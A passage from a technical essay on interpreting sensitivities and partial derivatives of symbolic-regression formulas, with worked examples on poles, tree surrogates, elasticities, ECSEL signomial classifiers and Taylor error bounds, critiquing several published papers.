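If age is scaled from 0 for the youngest passenger to 1 for the oldest, only one pole remains, at 0.767, which would be about age 61 if ages ranged from 0 to 80. The output is −0.69 for the youngest passenger and 1.48 for the oldest, so the oldest gets a higher output even though the slope is negative wherever it is defined. If x is instead the number of standard deviations from the mean age, the inner tangent has poles 1.57 standard deviations above and below the mean, and the outer tangent's poles cluster around both.

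The method's language model extracted tan(x) from the formula and annotated it as capturing steep changes. Cheng and colleagues interpret the result as "the rescue-priority steep-change effect of age", which they connect to rescuing children first, the limited mobility of the elderly and a sharp transition in middle age.

The evidence for this reading is weak. The reading is about survival, but the data record who was transported. The extracted feature also slopes upward everywhere, while the formula it came from slopes downward. A later model can reverse the sign, but then the direction comes from that model. The number of steep changes also depends on the unknown scaling. With age in years, tan(x) has one about every three years. On the 0-to-1 scale it has none, since its slope only grows from 1 to 3.4. Standardised ages fit the interpretation best because they give two steep places, but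 at each one the tangent rises without limit and then jumps to large negative values, which is an odd shape for a threshold.

Together, the features from this method slightly raised the accuracy of one predictor, TabPFN, from 80.79 to 81.27 per cent on these data. Because this result is for the whole set of features, it can't confirm an account of any one of them.

### Smooth formulas for models made of steps

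Random forests and XGBoost combine many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases into groups by comparing features with thresholds, such as age ≤ 50, and predicts the same value for every case in a group. The combined predictions therefore form flat steps, and their derivative is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined.

A smooth surrogate for such a model must slope somewhere, and the surrogate's own shape determines how steeply. Suppose a tree predicts 10 up to age 50 and 20 above it, and we approximate it with 15 + 5 tanh((age − 50)/s), where s sets the width of the transition in years. For the table, we assume ages are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and we measure fit as the share of the tree's variance that the formula reproduces.

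| Width s | Fit | Slope at 50 | Slope at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.961 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.992 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 50 | 0 |

All three formulas fit well. In *Learning outside the Black-Box*, the surrogates' average fit exceeded 0.95 in nine of ten combinations of model and data set. But the three formulas' slopes at 50 range from 1 to 50, and the slope grows without limit as the fit improves. The tree has no slope at 50, so these slopes reflect how each formula smooths the step.

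*Learning outside the Black-Box* warns that Symbolic Pursuit may not suit discontinuous black boxes, such as decision trees and random forests, without some adaptation, because it produces continuous formulas. The paper's tests on real data used neural networks and support vector machines, which are continuous. The warning also applies to classifiers that output only a label, such as "buy" or "sell", since a label changes abruptly too. Explaining the predicted probability instead solves the problem if that probability is smooth, but a decision tree's is not smooth.

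Other gradient-based explanations also have trouble with trees. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline to the case being explained, was unstable only with tree-based models in the benchmark of Aldeia and de França. Zero gradients are a likely reason. An exact calculation along the path would give zero, and the result of a numerical one depends on whether its small steps cross a threshold.

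A comparison over a wider step is more informative. From age 40 to 60, the tree's prediction rises by 10 and the smooth formula's prediction, with s = 5, rises by 9.6, so the formula closely reproduces a change that is present in the tree itself.

### Yes-or-no features, counts and categories

A derivative describes how the prediction responds to a small change in a feature, but some features cannot change by a small amount. Aldeia and de França therefore define the partial effect of a discrete feature as the change in the prediction when the feature changes by one unit. For a yes-or-no feature, we hold the other features at their values for the case and subtract the prediction with the feature at 0 from the prediction with it at 1.

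The derivative can be far from this difference, as it is for another feature from Cheng and colleagues, x · tan(x), where x indicates whether a passenger spent the voyage in cryogenic sleep. With the usual coding of 1 for yes and 0 for no, the derivative is 0 at x = 0 and 4.98 at x = 1, but the only possible change in x, from 0 to 1, raises the feature by 1.56.

The feature x · tan(x) equals 0 for a passenger who is awake and 1.56 for one who is asleep, so it is the original feature multiplied by 1.56. Cheng and colleagues interpret it as protection that amplifies itself, but any amplification would have to appear between those two values, and no passenger falls between them.

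Counts need similar care. On survey data about contraceptive choice, the same search returned a formula that simplifies to

min(children − wife's education, cos(tan(husband's education)))

Take a couple with three children, and suppose the education codes enter unscaled, with 3 for the wife and 4 for the husband. The formula gives min(0, 0.40) = 0, and its derivative with respect to the number of children is 1. A fourth child would raise the output by only 0.40, because the minimum caps it there, and a fifth would add nothing. Having two children instead of three would lower the output by 1. The analyst should therefore say which step the reported difference refers to, including its direction.

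Even a difference of one unit means nothing if the numbers are only labels. The language model described the spaceship passengers' journeys by subtracting the code of the home planet from the code of the destination. Cheng and colleagues read larger differences as more remote destinations. But renumbering the planets would change the differences, and could reverse their signs, even though the journeys stayed the same. For such a feature, the analyst can instead compare the predictions for two named categories.

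### Certifying that a region has no pole

Testing the formula at many points can miss a pole between them. Interval arithmetic avoids this by computing with whole ranges. The analyst gives each feature a range, then works up the expression tree, finding a range at each node that contains every possible value. The formula has no pole in the region if no denominator's range contains zero and no tangent's argument has a range that contains one of the tangent's poles. The arguments of logarithms must also stay above zero, and so must the arguments of roots for the formula to be differentiable.

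Abroshan and colleagues print a surrogate with the denominator 0.016 x1² + 0.204 x1 + 0.426. For x1 between 0 and 1, the first term lies in [0, 0.016] and the second in [0, 0.204], so the denominator lies in [0.426, 0.646] and cannot be zero. This guarantee covers only that interval, and the formula does have poles outside it, at x1 ≈ −2.63 and x1 ≈ −10.12.

In the tangent formula, when age x on the 0-to-1 scale runs from 0 to 0.7, the inner tangent lies in [0, 0.842] and the argument of the outer one lies in [−1.449, −0.607]. The nearest pole, at −1.571, is outside that range, so the formula has no jump in this region, and its negative derivative does show that older passengers score lower. If we extend the region to x = 1, the argument's range becomes [−2.164, −0.607], which contains the pole, and the check fails.

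The check can fail even when there is no pole. For x² − x + 1 with x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] + 1 = [0, 2], which includes zero although the true minimum is 0.75, because it treats the two appearances of x as if they could vary separately. Splitting the range in half gives [0.5, 1.25] for the lower half and [0.25, 1.5] for the upper half. Neither includes zero, so the expression has no zero between 0 and 1. Splitting takes much more computation with many features, since halving the range of each of ten features produces 1,024 regions.

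For some restricted forms, checking differentiability is almost trivial. With the functions that de Franca and Aldeia used in their sums of transformed products, a formula can fail to be differentiable only where a feature is zero and appears with a negative power or inside a logarithm or root. Their concrete formula is therefore smooth for every mix with positive amounts of cement, water and both aggregates, and a positive age. Slag and superplasticizer can be zero because they appear only with positive powers, outside the logarithm and the root.

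The same method can bound the sensitivities. In the running example, with x1 from 1 to 10 and x2 from 2 to 6, the sensitivity to x1 lies in [1, 10] + [1, 3] = [2, 13], which is positive throughout.

A search can impose such a property as a shape constraint, rejecting any candidate formula whose derivative might have the wrong sign. Aldeia and de França list the ability to enforce monotonicity, convexity or symmetry among the benefits of working with formulas. The constraint must also rule out poles. On the full range from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic gives the tangent formula's derivative an upper bound of −1 and no lower bound. A program that checked only the upper bound would accept the formula as decreasing, even though the oldest passenger scores higher than the youngest. Requiring both bounds to be finite would reject it. A formula with a denominator whose range contains zero should fail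 the check even when the division is protected, because the protected formula still jumps where the denominator is zero.

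## Reading a partial derivative in the units of a decision

Every sensitivity has a unit, the unit of the output divided by the unit of the feature. In the concrete formula of de Franca and Aldeia, the example mix has a sensitivity of 0.132 per kilogram of cement and 3.603 per day of age. With these units, age appears to matter 27 times as much as cement. If we record age in minutes instead, its sensitivity falls to 0.0025 and cement appears to matter 53 times as much as age, although every prediction stays the same.

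In general, multiplying a feature by a constant divides its sensitivity by that constant. An analyst can therefore rank raw sensitivities only for features measured in the same unit, such as cement and water. Other comparisons need a common scale, and the right one depends on the decision.

### Three common scales

The table applies three scales to the running example, f = 10 ln(x1) + 0.5 x1 x2, at (4, 2). It assumes that the standard deviations in the data are 0.5 for x1 and 2 for x2, and that the decision-maker could raise x1 by 0.2 or x2 by 0.25.

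| Measure | Formula | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensitivity | ∂f/∂xj | 3.5 | 2 |
| Per standard deviation | σj · ∂f/∂xj | 1.75 | 4 |
| Per feasible step | Δj · ∂f/∂xj | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Elasticity | (xj / f) · ∂f/∂xj | 0.78 | 0.22 |

The standard deviation, σj, measures how much a feature varies between cases. Multiplying the partial derivative by it helps explain why predictions differ across the data, but some features that vary widely, such as a patient's age, can't be changed. The result also depends on the sample. A clinic that treats only people in their sixties would get a smaller figure for age than a general hospital, even with the same formula.

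The feasible step, Δj, has to come from outside the formula, for example from a budget or a dose limit. For a curved formula, it is safer to compute the predictions before and after the step and subtract. Raising x1 from 4 to 4.2 adds 0.688 to the prediction, slightly less than the 0.70 in the table. If money is the constraint, we can divide each sensitivity by the price of a unit. At prices of 7 for x1 and 2 for x2, spending one unit of money raises the output by 0.5 if spent on x1 and by 1 if spent on x2.

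An elasticity is the percentage change in the output per one per cent change in a feature. Raising x1 by one per cent, or 0.04, adds about 0.14 to the prediction of 17.86, which is a 0.78 per cent increase, so the elasticity is about 0.78. Changing a feature's units from kilograms to grams doesn't change its elasticity. For the concrete mix, leaving out the slag term, whose coefficient is lost, the elasticities are 3.8 for cement and 1.8 for age. Cement now ranks first because one per cent of it is 1.78 kg, while one per cent of a three-day age is only 43 minutes.

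An elasticity is meaningful only if the input and the output both have a meaningful zero. One per cent of 20 °C is 0.2 °C, but the same temperature is 68 °F, and one per cent of that is 0.68 °F, or 0.38 °C. The elasticity in Fahrenheit is therefore 1.9 times the elasticity in Celsius. Adding 100 to the output f changes none of its sensitivities but lowers the elasticity with respect to x1 from 0.78 to 0.12. If the output is near zero, a small absolute change is a large percentage change.

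### Signomial scores and their elasticities

Elasticities are simplest in formulas made of powers. A signomial is a sum of terms, each of which multiplies a coefficient by features raised to real-number powers. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *ECSEL*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, build classifiers from signomials. Each class c has its own score:

zc(x) = Σk αck · x1^βck1 · x2^βck2 · … · xm^βckm

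Training adjusts the coefficients α and the exponents β together by gradient descent. A penalty on the size of the exponents pushes those of unhelpful features towards zero, which shortens the formula. Because a real-number power requires a positive input, ECSEL first rescales the features, for example to between 1 and 10.

Signomials suit physics, where they make up 45 of the 100 equations in a standard benchmark. On 58 equations from collections with many signomials, ECSEL recovered the exact formula in 95.9 per cent of runs on average, compared with 59.1 per cent for the best competitor.

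If a score has one term, its elasticity to each feature is simply that feature's exponent, at every point. With several terms, and a positive total score, the elasticity is

Ecj(x) = Σk (zck / zc) · βckj

where zck is the value of term k. Each exponent counts in proportion to its term's share of the score. Lumadjeng and colleagues illustrate this with an invented cancer score:

z = 0.7 · size^1.6 · irregularity^0.8 + 0.5 · biomarker^1.8 · irregularity^0.4

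For a patient with a size of 3, a biomarker level of 1 and an irregularity of 2, the first term supplies 91 per cent of the score. The score's elasticity is 1.46 with respect to size and 0.15 with respect to the biomarker level. If the size is 1 and the biomarker level is 3 instead, the elasticity is 0.33 for size and 1.43 for the biomarker level.

When some terms are negative, a term's share can exceed 1 or fall below 0, so the elasticity can lie outside the range of the exponents. The elasticity is also undefined when the score is zero or negative. The log-gradient, Gcj = Σk βckj · zck, avoids both problems because it measures the absolute change in the score. A one per cent increase in the feature changes the score by about 0.01 times Gcj. For larger proportional changes, the signomial form gives the exact new score.

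### From a score to a probability

A decision usually depends on which class wins or how probable it is. Between two classes, the sensitivity of the margin is the difference of their log-gradients, GAj − GBj. To get probabilities, ECSEL applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The sensitivity of a probability is then

∂pc/∂ln(xj) = pc · (Gcj − Σr pr · Grj)

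The sum is the average log-gradient over all classes, weighted by probability. A feature raises a class's probability only if its log-gradient for that class is above this average. A feature can therefore raise a class's score while lowering its probability.

Suppose class A has the score 0.5x and class B has the score 2√x. At x = 1 the scores are 0.5 and 2, and A's probability is 18.2 per cent. Increasing x by 10 per cent raises A's score by 0.05 and B's by 0.098, and A's probability falls to 17.5 per cent. The formula also gives a fall, because GA is 0.5 and GB is 1, which puts GA below their weighted average of 0.91.

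In this example, A has the larger exponent, 1 against 0.5, but its margin over the other class still falls. Lumadjeng and colleagues write that, for one-term scores, the margin formula shows how differences between exponents drive the competition between classes. This holds only after we multiply each exponent by its score.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. Adding the same function of the features to every score changes the scores' sensitivities without changing the probabilities. A single score's sensitivity can therefore be misleading even when the model predicts well.

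Makinoshima and colleagues give an example from their model of choices, where the scores are utilities. They generated data in which each unit of a feature x3 raised the utility of option 3 by 3 and had no effect on options 1 and 2. Their fitted formula gave x3 a marginal utility of 0.694 for option 3, −0.340 for option 1 and −0.355 for option 2. Someone reading the formula for option 1 alone would wrongly conclude that x3 makes that option less attractive in itself. To predict choices, x3 only has to raise the utility of option 3 relative to the others, which it does in the fitted formula. The formula correctly predicted 96.4 per cent of the test choices, against 96.5 per cent for the true utilities.

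The fitted differences, 1.03 and 1.05, are also only about a third of the true difference of 3. A penalty on large weights during training may have shrunk them. Accuracy cannot show that the differences are too small, because it depends only on which option has the highest utility. A decision about probabilities also depends on the size of the difference.

### How well ECSEL classifies

Lumadjeng and colleagues compared ECSEL with logistic regression, random forests, XGBoost, support vector machines and a neural network on 11 datasets, allowing ECSEL at most three terms per class. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that are flagged).

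ECSEL had the highest F1 on four datasets and came within one percentage point of the best method on five more. The paper names two datasets with very unequal classes as the exceptions, but its full results show gaps of under a point on both. The larger gaps are 3.3 points on data about irises and 3.2 points on data about contraceptive choice.

Some of these differences rest on very few cases. The gap on the iris test set is one flower out of 30. On the seeds data, ECSEL beat logistic regression by two seeds out of 42, but logistic regression led by 96.4 to 94.7 in cross-validation, which averages over several splits of the training data. ECSEL's clearest win was on liver disease, where its F1 was 74.4 against 63.0 for XGBoost. ECSEL identified 14 of the 33 healthy people in the test set, and XGBoost two. ECSEL also led XGBoost in cross-validation, by 69.4 to 61.9.

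Overall, the signomial form seems to lose little accuracy on these datasets. The results don't show whether a reader would interpret the exponents correctly.

### One per cent after rescaling

In ECSEL, "one per cent" refers to the rescaled feature. Suppose ages run from 20 to 80 and the program maps them to the range from 1 to 10. An age of x years becomes u = 1 + 0.15(x − 20). By the chain rule, the elasticity to real age is the exponent times 0.15x/u.

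| Age | Rescaled age | Elasticity to real age |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 3 × exponent |
| 50 | 5.5 | 1.36 × exponent |
| 80 | 10 | 1.2 × exponent |

This is because rescaling moves the zero, as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does. The rescaled age would be zero at 13⅓ years, so one per cent of it is one per cent of the years lived since that age. For a 50-year-old, that is 0.37 of a year, while one per cent of their real age is 0.5 of a year.

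With an exponent of 0.5, the elasticity to age in years is therefore 1.5 at age 20 and 0.68 at age 50. Lumadjeng and colleagues say that a term's exponent is its elasticity across the whole input space, which is correct for the rescaled features but not for age in years. The ranking of exponents also depends on the smallest and largest values in the data, so one extreme case can change it.

### The online shop

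The first case study uses 12,330 visits to an online shop, of which 15.5 per cent ended in a purchase. ECSEL learned a one-term score, z, which multiplies 0.10 by seven features raised to these exponents:

| Feature | Exponent |
|---|---|
| PVER | 1.09 |
| ShopIntensity | 0.66 |
| PageValues | 0.47 |
| ExitRates | −0.41 |
| Administrative | −0.14 |
| Month | 0.07 |
| IsReturn | −0.04 |

PageValues and ExitRates are averages over the pages visited, Administrative counts account-management pages, and IsReturn marks returning visitors. PVER is PageValues divided by ExitRates. ShopIntensity combines PageValues with measures of product browsing. The model converts z to a probability with the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and predicts a purchase when the probability is above 0.559. It identified 75.7 per cent of purchases, compared with 66.6 per cent for XGBoost, but XGBoost had a higher F1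 score, 67.0 compared with 64.5.

Lumadjeng and colleagues call PVER the dominant predictor because it has the largest exponent. Shapley values for a random forest ranked the features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The exponents are harder to use as a guide to what the shop could change.

All the features are rescaled to run from 1 to 10. PageValues originally ran from 0 to 361, so at an original value of 10, the elasticity is about 0.09 with respect to the original feature, compared with 0.47 for the rescaled one.

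The shop also cannot raise PVER while PageValues and ExitRates stay fixed. ExitRates has an exponent of −0.41 and is also the denominator of PVER. If the exponents applied to the original features, the total elasticity with respect to ExitRates would be −0.41 − 1.09 = −1.50. A more useful analysis would apply the chain rule through the constructed features to the quantities the shop measures.

The effect on the probability varies far more than the exponents suggest. The paper reports a sensitivity to a proportional change in PVER of 0.026 for a visit with a predicted probability p of 0.524, and 0.223 for a visit with a p of 0.746. Increasing rescaled PVER by one per cent raises the score z by 1.09 per cent for both visits, but it adds 0.03 percentage points to the first probability and 0.22 to the second. Both reported sensitivities equal p(1 − p) · z · 1.09, as the printed formula implies.

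Even so, these are not changes in the purchase rate. Every factor in the printed score is positive, so z is positive and every visit gets a probability above 0.5, although fewer than one visit in six ended in a purchase. The paper warns that ECSEL's probabilities may need to be calibrated to match observed frequencies. It also reports a probability of 0.450 for one visit, which the printed formula cannot produce. A negative constant missing from the printed formula would explain that value, but then the exponents would no longer be the elasticities of the full score.

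### The fraud detector

The second case study uses PaySim, a simulated log of about 6.3 million mobile-money transactions, of which 0.13 per cent are fraudulent. The score, z, is the sum of a negative term, with a coefficient of −0.07, and a positive term, with a coefficient of 0.09. Each term multiplies its coefficient by features raised to the exponents in the table, where a dash marks a feature that the term does not use:

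| Feature | First term (negative) | Second term (positive) |
|---|---|---|
| OBO | – | 1.42 |
| NBO | – | −0.04 |
| A | 0.02 | – |
| CO | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| T | −0.06 | – |
| P | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| D | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| exD | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| exO | −0.03 | – |

A is the amount, and OBO and NBO are the sender's balance before and after the transaction. P, CO, T and D mark payments, cash-outs, transfers and debits, while exO and exD mark external accounts. At a threshold of 0.904, 94.3 per cent of the transactions that ECSEL flagged were fraudulent, and it found 68.1 per cent of all fraud. XGBoost's precision was slightly lower, at 92.1 per cent, but it found 87.8 per cent of the fraud.

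Lumadjeng and colleagues conclude from the exponent of 1.42 that fraudsters disproportionately target accounts with high balances. But the exponent applies to OBO after preprocessing, which takes the logarithm of the balance, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, σ. If u is the result, shifted to be positive, the elasticity of the second term with respect to the balance is 1.42/(σu), so the term grows proportionally faster than the balance only where σu is below 1.42. The paper gives neither σ nor the shift, but σ may well be large, since the logarithm is −13.8 for an empty account and 11.5 for a balance of 100,000. The fraudsters are also simulated, so the exponent could at most describe the simulator's rules.

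According to the paper, the transaction markers keep their values of 0 and 1. The printed formula would then always divide by zero, because its first term has negative exponents for CO, T and D, and at least two of these are zero for any transaction, which has only one type. The program presumably shifts the markers too, and the elasticities depend on that shift.

Reading the terms one at a time is also a problem because the cash-out marker shrinks both the negative term and the positive term. Lumadjeng and colleagues describe the first term, which is negative, as a filter that lets the model flag cash-outs and transfers because these markers shrink it. At the threshold, where z is about 2.24, the log-gradient for cash-outs is positive only if the negative term's magnitude exceeds 1.68, which is 24 times its coefficient. We can't tell whether it does without the missing shift.

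### Marginal utility and the value of time

In economics, a marginal utility is hard to use by itself because utility has no natural unit, but the ratio of two marginal utilities does have one. For example, dividing the marginal utility of travel time by that of cost gives the value of time, which is how much money a traveller would give up to save a minute.

Makinoshima and colleagues compared their method with a linear model designed by experts, using a Swiss survey about travel by train, car or a proposed underground magnetic train. The expert model has coefficients of −1.33 for time and −0.517 for cost, a ratio of 2.57. The data were rescaled to run from 0 to 10, so converting this ratio to francs per minute requires the original ranges. If costs originally spanned 300 francs and times spanned 600 minutes, the value of time would be 2.57 × 300/600, or about 1.29 francs a minute.

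Their own formula predicted more of the test choices, 67.6 per cent against 64.3 per cent. It contains terms such as car time divided by car cost, which they relate to the value of time. However, the value of time is a ratio of derivatives, not of the amounts themselves. In a nonlinear formula it differs between travellers, so the analyst must compute it for each one or choose a summary statistic.

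### Summaries over many people

Three summaries are common:

- The average marginal effect computes the sensitivity for each person and averages the results.
- The effect at the mean computes one sensitivity, for a person with the average value of every feature.
- The mean absolute effect averages the sizes of the sensitivities and ignores their signs.

In the running example, four people at (1, 2), (4, 2), (4, 6) and (10, 2) have sensitivities to x1 of 11, 3.5, 5.5 and 2, so the average marginal effect is 5.5. At their mean point, (4.75, 3), the sensitivity is only 3.6. The two differ because 10/x1 is curved, and the person with the smallest x1 raises the average a great deal. For x2, whose sensitivity is 0.5 x1, the average and the value at the mean point are both 2.375.

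The average marginal effect suits a policy that changes a feature by the same small amount for everyone. Raising x1 by 0.01 for all four people adds about 0.01 × 4 × 5.5 = 0.22 to the total of their predictions. The effect at the mean applies to one person with the average value of every feature, and that person may not exist. For example, if car ownership is coded as 0 or 1 and half the people in the data own a car, the mean is 0.5, a value no person can have.

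Sensitivities with opposite signs can cancel in the average marginal effect. In the formula x1 x2, the sensitivity to x1 equals x2. If x2 is −1 for half the people and 1 for the other half, x1 matters equally for everyone, with a mean absolute effect of 1, but its average marginal effect is 0.

Aldeia and de França define global importance as a mean absolute effect, but they hold the other features at representative values while varying the feature of interest. If the representative value of x2 is its mean, 0, the importance of x1 is 0 for every person. Taking absolute values can't recover the effect, because setting x2 to its mean has already removed it.

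Authors use "marginal effect" for more than one of these quantities. Econometricians often mean the average marginal effect, which is a single signed number. ITEA, de Franca and Aldeia's algorithm, describes a feature's importance with a function, so the importance changes from point to point. Before comparing two marginal effects, a reader should check whether each is a function or a number, whether the author took absolute values, and at what values the other features were fixed.

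### What averages of derivatives hide

Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, study what gets lost when an analyst averages derivatives. One of their tests uses the formula

Y = X1² + 2 X2 + 0.1 ∛X3

with 50,000 values of each feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The features share a scale, so we can compare their sensitivities directly. The table gives the values that the distribution implies, along with the effect of a full step from 0 to 1.

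| Measure | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 2 X1 | 2 | 1/(30 ∛(X3²)) |
| Average marginal effect | 0 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Mean absolute effect | 1.60 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Effect of a step from 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |

The influence of X1 does not show up at all in the average marginal effect, but it does in the mean absolute effect. The sensitivity to X3 grows without limit as X3 approaches zero, even though its mean absolute effect is small. In a sample of 50,000 draws, the X3 value closest to zero is typically about 0.00002 away, where the sensitivity is about 45. The highest sensitivity to X1 in such a sample is typically between 8 and 9.

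To reveal such regions, Pizarroso and colleagues raise the size of each sensitivity to a power α, average the results and take the α-th root. With α = 1, this gives the mean absolute effect. Larger values of α give more weight to the highest sensitivities, and as α grows the result approaches the maximum in the data. They plot the result against α for each feature. A flat curve, like the one for X2, means the sensitivity has the same size everywhere. The curve for X3 starts near zero and climbs steeply once α passes 4.

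Pizarroso and colleagues acknowledge that the plot does not show whether a rise comes from the feature's own curvature or from an interaction with another feature. The plot also does not show how wide the steep region is. They conclude that changes in X3 near zero produce large changes in the output, but moving X3 from −0.001 to 0.001 changes Y by only 0.02. The slope is steep over an interval too short to matter for most decisions. A high maximum is therefore a good reason to compute how much the output changes over a feasible step.

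A few extreme sensitivities can also dominate an average. Makinoshima and colleagues propose averaging marginal utilities over travellers, and report that time and cost have effects orders of magnitude larger than the other features. Their formula for the utility of the train includes the term 0.28 divided by the train time. They rescaled times to start at 0, then replaced zeros with a small value such as 0.0001, where the derivative of this term is −28 million. If they rescaled train times separately, at least one traveller has that value. Among 9,036 observations, one such traveller would shift the average by about −3,100. The median sensitivity, or a plot of all the sensitivities, would show whether time matters that much to most travellers.

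### Checking an explanation in words

Decision-makers often receive a sentence instead of a derivative, and a language model may have written it. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, test such descriptions against the formula. One language model describes the formula in words, and a second, given only that description, tries to reconstruct the formula. A program then compares the two formulas at 200 points. The description passes if their outputs differ by no more than 2 per cent of the outcome's standard deviation at every point.

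If the description fails, the first model writes a more detailed one. There are five levels of detail, from a single overall trend to a full account of every term. The same small model, Llama 3 8B, filled both roles, with different instructions for each.

Of 250 runs on formulas from PySR, 84.0 per cent produced a description that passed, and 57.2 per cent passed at one of the two least detailed levels. All 50 runs passed on a dataset where PySR always found the product of two features. The lowest pass rate, 62 per cent, was on a standard test problem where PySR's formulas were longer. On four of the five datasets, results varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between different formulas, so the language model causes much of the difficulty.

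A pass means the description matches the formula, even if the formula fits the data poorly. On one dataset the formulas explained only 12 to 30 per cent of the variance, yet 90 per cent of the runs passed. Some passes also partly depend on information outside the description. When the second model's first attempt fails, it tries again with its wrong formula and a diagnosis of the size of the error.

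The check compares outputs, not gradients, so a description could omit a feature whose contribution stays within the tolerance, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the sensitivity to it is zero. The third-level instructions also require the first model to describe effects as strong, moderate or weak, but the check doesn't test these adjectives. A description could label a weak effect strong and still pass, as long as the second model recovered the right formula.

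We can test a statement about a sensitivity directly if it gives the point, the step and the output. For the running example, one such statement is "At (4, 2), raising x1 by one per cent while x2 stays fixed raises the prediction by about 0.78 per cent." The formula gives 17.863 at (4, 2) and 18.002 at (4.04, 2), an increase of 0.78 per cent, as stated. "The prediction depends more on x1 than on x2" gives no point or unit. It is true of the elasticities at (4, 2) but false of the raw sensitivities at (10, 2).

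## How far from the point a sensitivity holds

A sensitivity is exact only at the point where we compute it. For the running example, f = 10 ln(x1) + 0.5 x1 x2, the sensitivity to x1 at (4, 2) is 3.5. If x1 rises by a small step, 3.5 times the step is a good estimate of the change in the output, but the estimate gets worse as the step grows. With a formula, we can calculate a limit on this error in advance, or avoid the error by computing the change exactly.

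### The error of the linear estimate

Multiplying a sensitivity by a step of size h gives the first-order Taylor approximation:

f(x1 + h, x2) ≈ f(x1, x2) + h · ∂f/∂x1

The approximation treats the slope as constant along the step, but the slope changes at a rate equal to the second derivative. Suppose the size of the second derivative never exceeds M between the two ends of the step. After a distance s, the slope then differs from its starting value by at most M · s. Adding up these differences from s = 0 to s = h gives the bound:

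error ≤ M h² / 2

The second derivative of f with respect to x1 is −10/x1². Its magnitude is largest where x1 is smallest, so M is 10/4² = 0.625 for any step up from 4, and 10/3² = 1.11 for a step down to 3. x2 is 2 throughout the table.

| New x1 | Estimated change | Actual change | Error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 0.350 | 0.347 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.231 | 0.269 | 0.313 |
| 8 | 14 | 10.931 | 3.069 | 5 |
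| 3 | −3.5 | −3.877 | 0.377 | 0.556 |

The error is 8 per cent of the actual change for the step to 5, and 28 per cent for the step to 8. The bound is close to the error for short steps and looser for long ones, because it uses the maximum curvature for the whole step.

We can also use the bound to choose a step. If we accept an error of up to 10 per cent of the estimated change, we need M h²/2 ≤ 0.1 × 3.5 h, so h can be at most 1.12. This limit is stricter than necessary here, since the error reaches 10 per cent at a step of about 1.37.

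The value of M must hold over the whole step, and a kink or pole anywhere along the step makes the bound invalid. Interval arithmetic can provide such a value.

### Curvature and interactions

Second derivatives can also improve the estimate. When x1 rises from 4 to 5, adding half the second derivative times h² lowers the estimate from 3.5 to 3.19, much closer to the actual 3.23. This correction also works only for short steps. When x1 rises from 4 to 12, the output rises by 18.99, but the linear estimate is 28 and the corrected one is 8, which is even further off.

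When two features change together, their interaction also affects the accuracy of the gradient estimate. The mixed second derivative of f is 0.5, so each unit added to x2 raises the sensitivity to x1 by 0.5. If both features rise by 1, from (4, 2) to (5, 3), the gradient estimate is 3.5 + 2 = 5.5. Curvature in x1 subtracts 0.27 and the interaction adds 0.5, so the actual change is 5.73. The two errors partly cancel here, but they would add up if x1 rose by 1 and x2 fell by 1. The gradient estimate would then be 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, and the actual change would be 0.73.

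### Computing the change exactly

An analyst who has the formula and a specific step in mind needs no approximation, only two evaluations and a subtraction. Some formulas make even this simpler. In ECSEL, the classifier of Lumadjeng and colleagues, each class score is a sum of products of powers. Multiplying a feature by q multiplies each term zk by q raised to that feature's exponent βk:

new score = Σ q^βk · zk

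If a score has one term and the feature's exponent is 2, a 10 per cent rise in the feature multiplies the score by 1.1² = 1.21, while the linear estimate is 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.20. Doubling the feature multiplies the score by 4, while the linear estimate is 3.

The rule works for several terms too. In the paper's invented cancer score, a patient with a tumour size of 3, a biomarker level of 1 and an irregularity of 2 scores 7.73. Halving the size lowers the score to 2.99, while the linear estimate of the new score is 2.07.

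The factor q applies to the rescaled feature. If ages are rescaled from 20–80 to 1–10, as before, doubling an age from 20 to 40 raises the rescaled age from 1 to 4, so a term with exponent 2 grows by a factor of 16.

Scholbeck and colleagues recommend replacing derivatives with forward marginal effects for every kind of model. A forward marginal effect is the exact change in the prediction after a step. Computing a derivative requires no step size, but they argue that people still interpret it as the effect of a step, usually one unit. In their illustration, this interpretation gives an error almost as large as the actual change.

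This is a good argument against reporting a derivative as the effect of a unit step, but a weaker one against using derivatives of formulas. The Taylor bound shows when the derivative nearly equals the effect of the step. A derivative such as 10/x1 + 0.5 x2 also gives the sensitivity at every point, whereas a forward marginal effect describes one step from one point.

A forward marginal effect also hides what happens along the way. For x², a step from −1 to 1 has an effect of 0, although the output falls from 1 to 0 and rises again. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore add a non-linearity measure, which compares the prediction along the step with a straight line between its two ends:

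1 − (squared distance from the line) / (squared distance from the mean prediction)

Both distances are totals over the whole step. *fmeffects* (2023), which presents an R package for these calculations, explains that a value of 1 means perfect linearity and a negative value means the mean prediction fits better than the line. For x² from −1 to 1, the measure is −5.

The measure can be near 1 even when the sensitivity at the starting point is inaccurate. For the step from 4 to 8 in f, the measure is 0.98, although the sensitivity at 4 overstates the change by 28 per cent. The function f stays close to the line between the two ends, but that line has a slope of 2.73, while the sensitivity at 4 is 3.5.

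A large step can also go outside the range of the data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on a feature that ranged from −5 to 5 and an outcome that followed a parabola. A step of 1 moved every case above 4 outside the training range, and the computed effects became irregular. They suggest shortening the step until it stays within the data. With a formula, the problem can be harder to notice, because the predictions often continue smoothly where there are no data. If x1 never exceeded 5 in the data, the change of 10.93 for a step to 8 would still be exact for f, but no observation would support it.

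### A zero sensitivity and a large contribution

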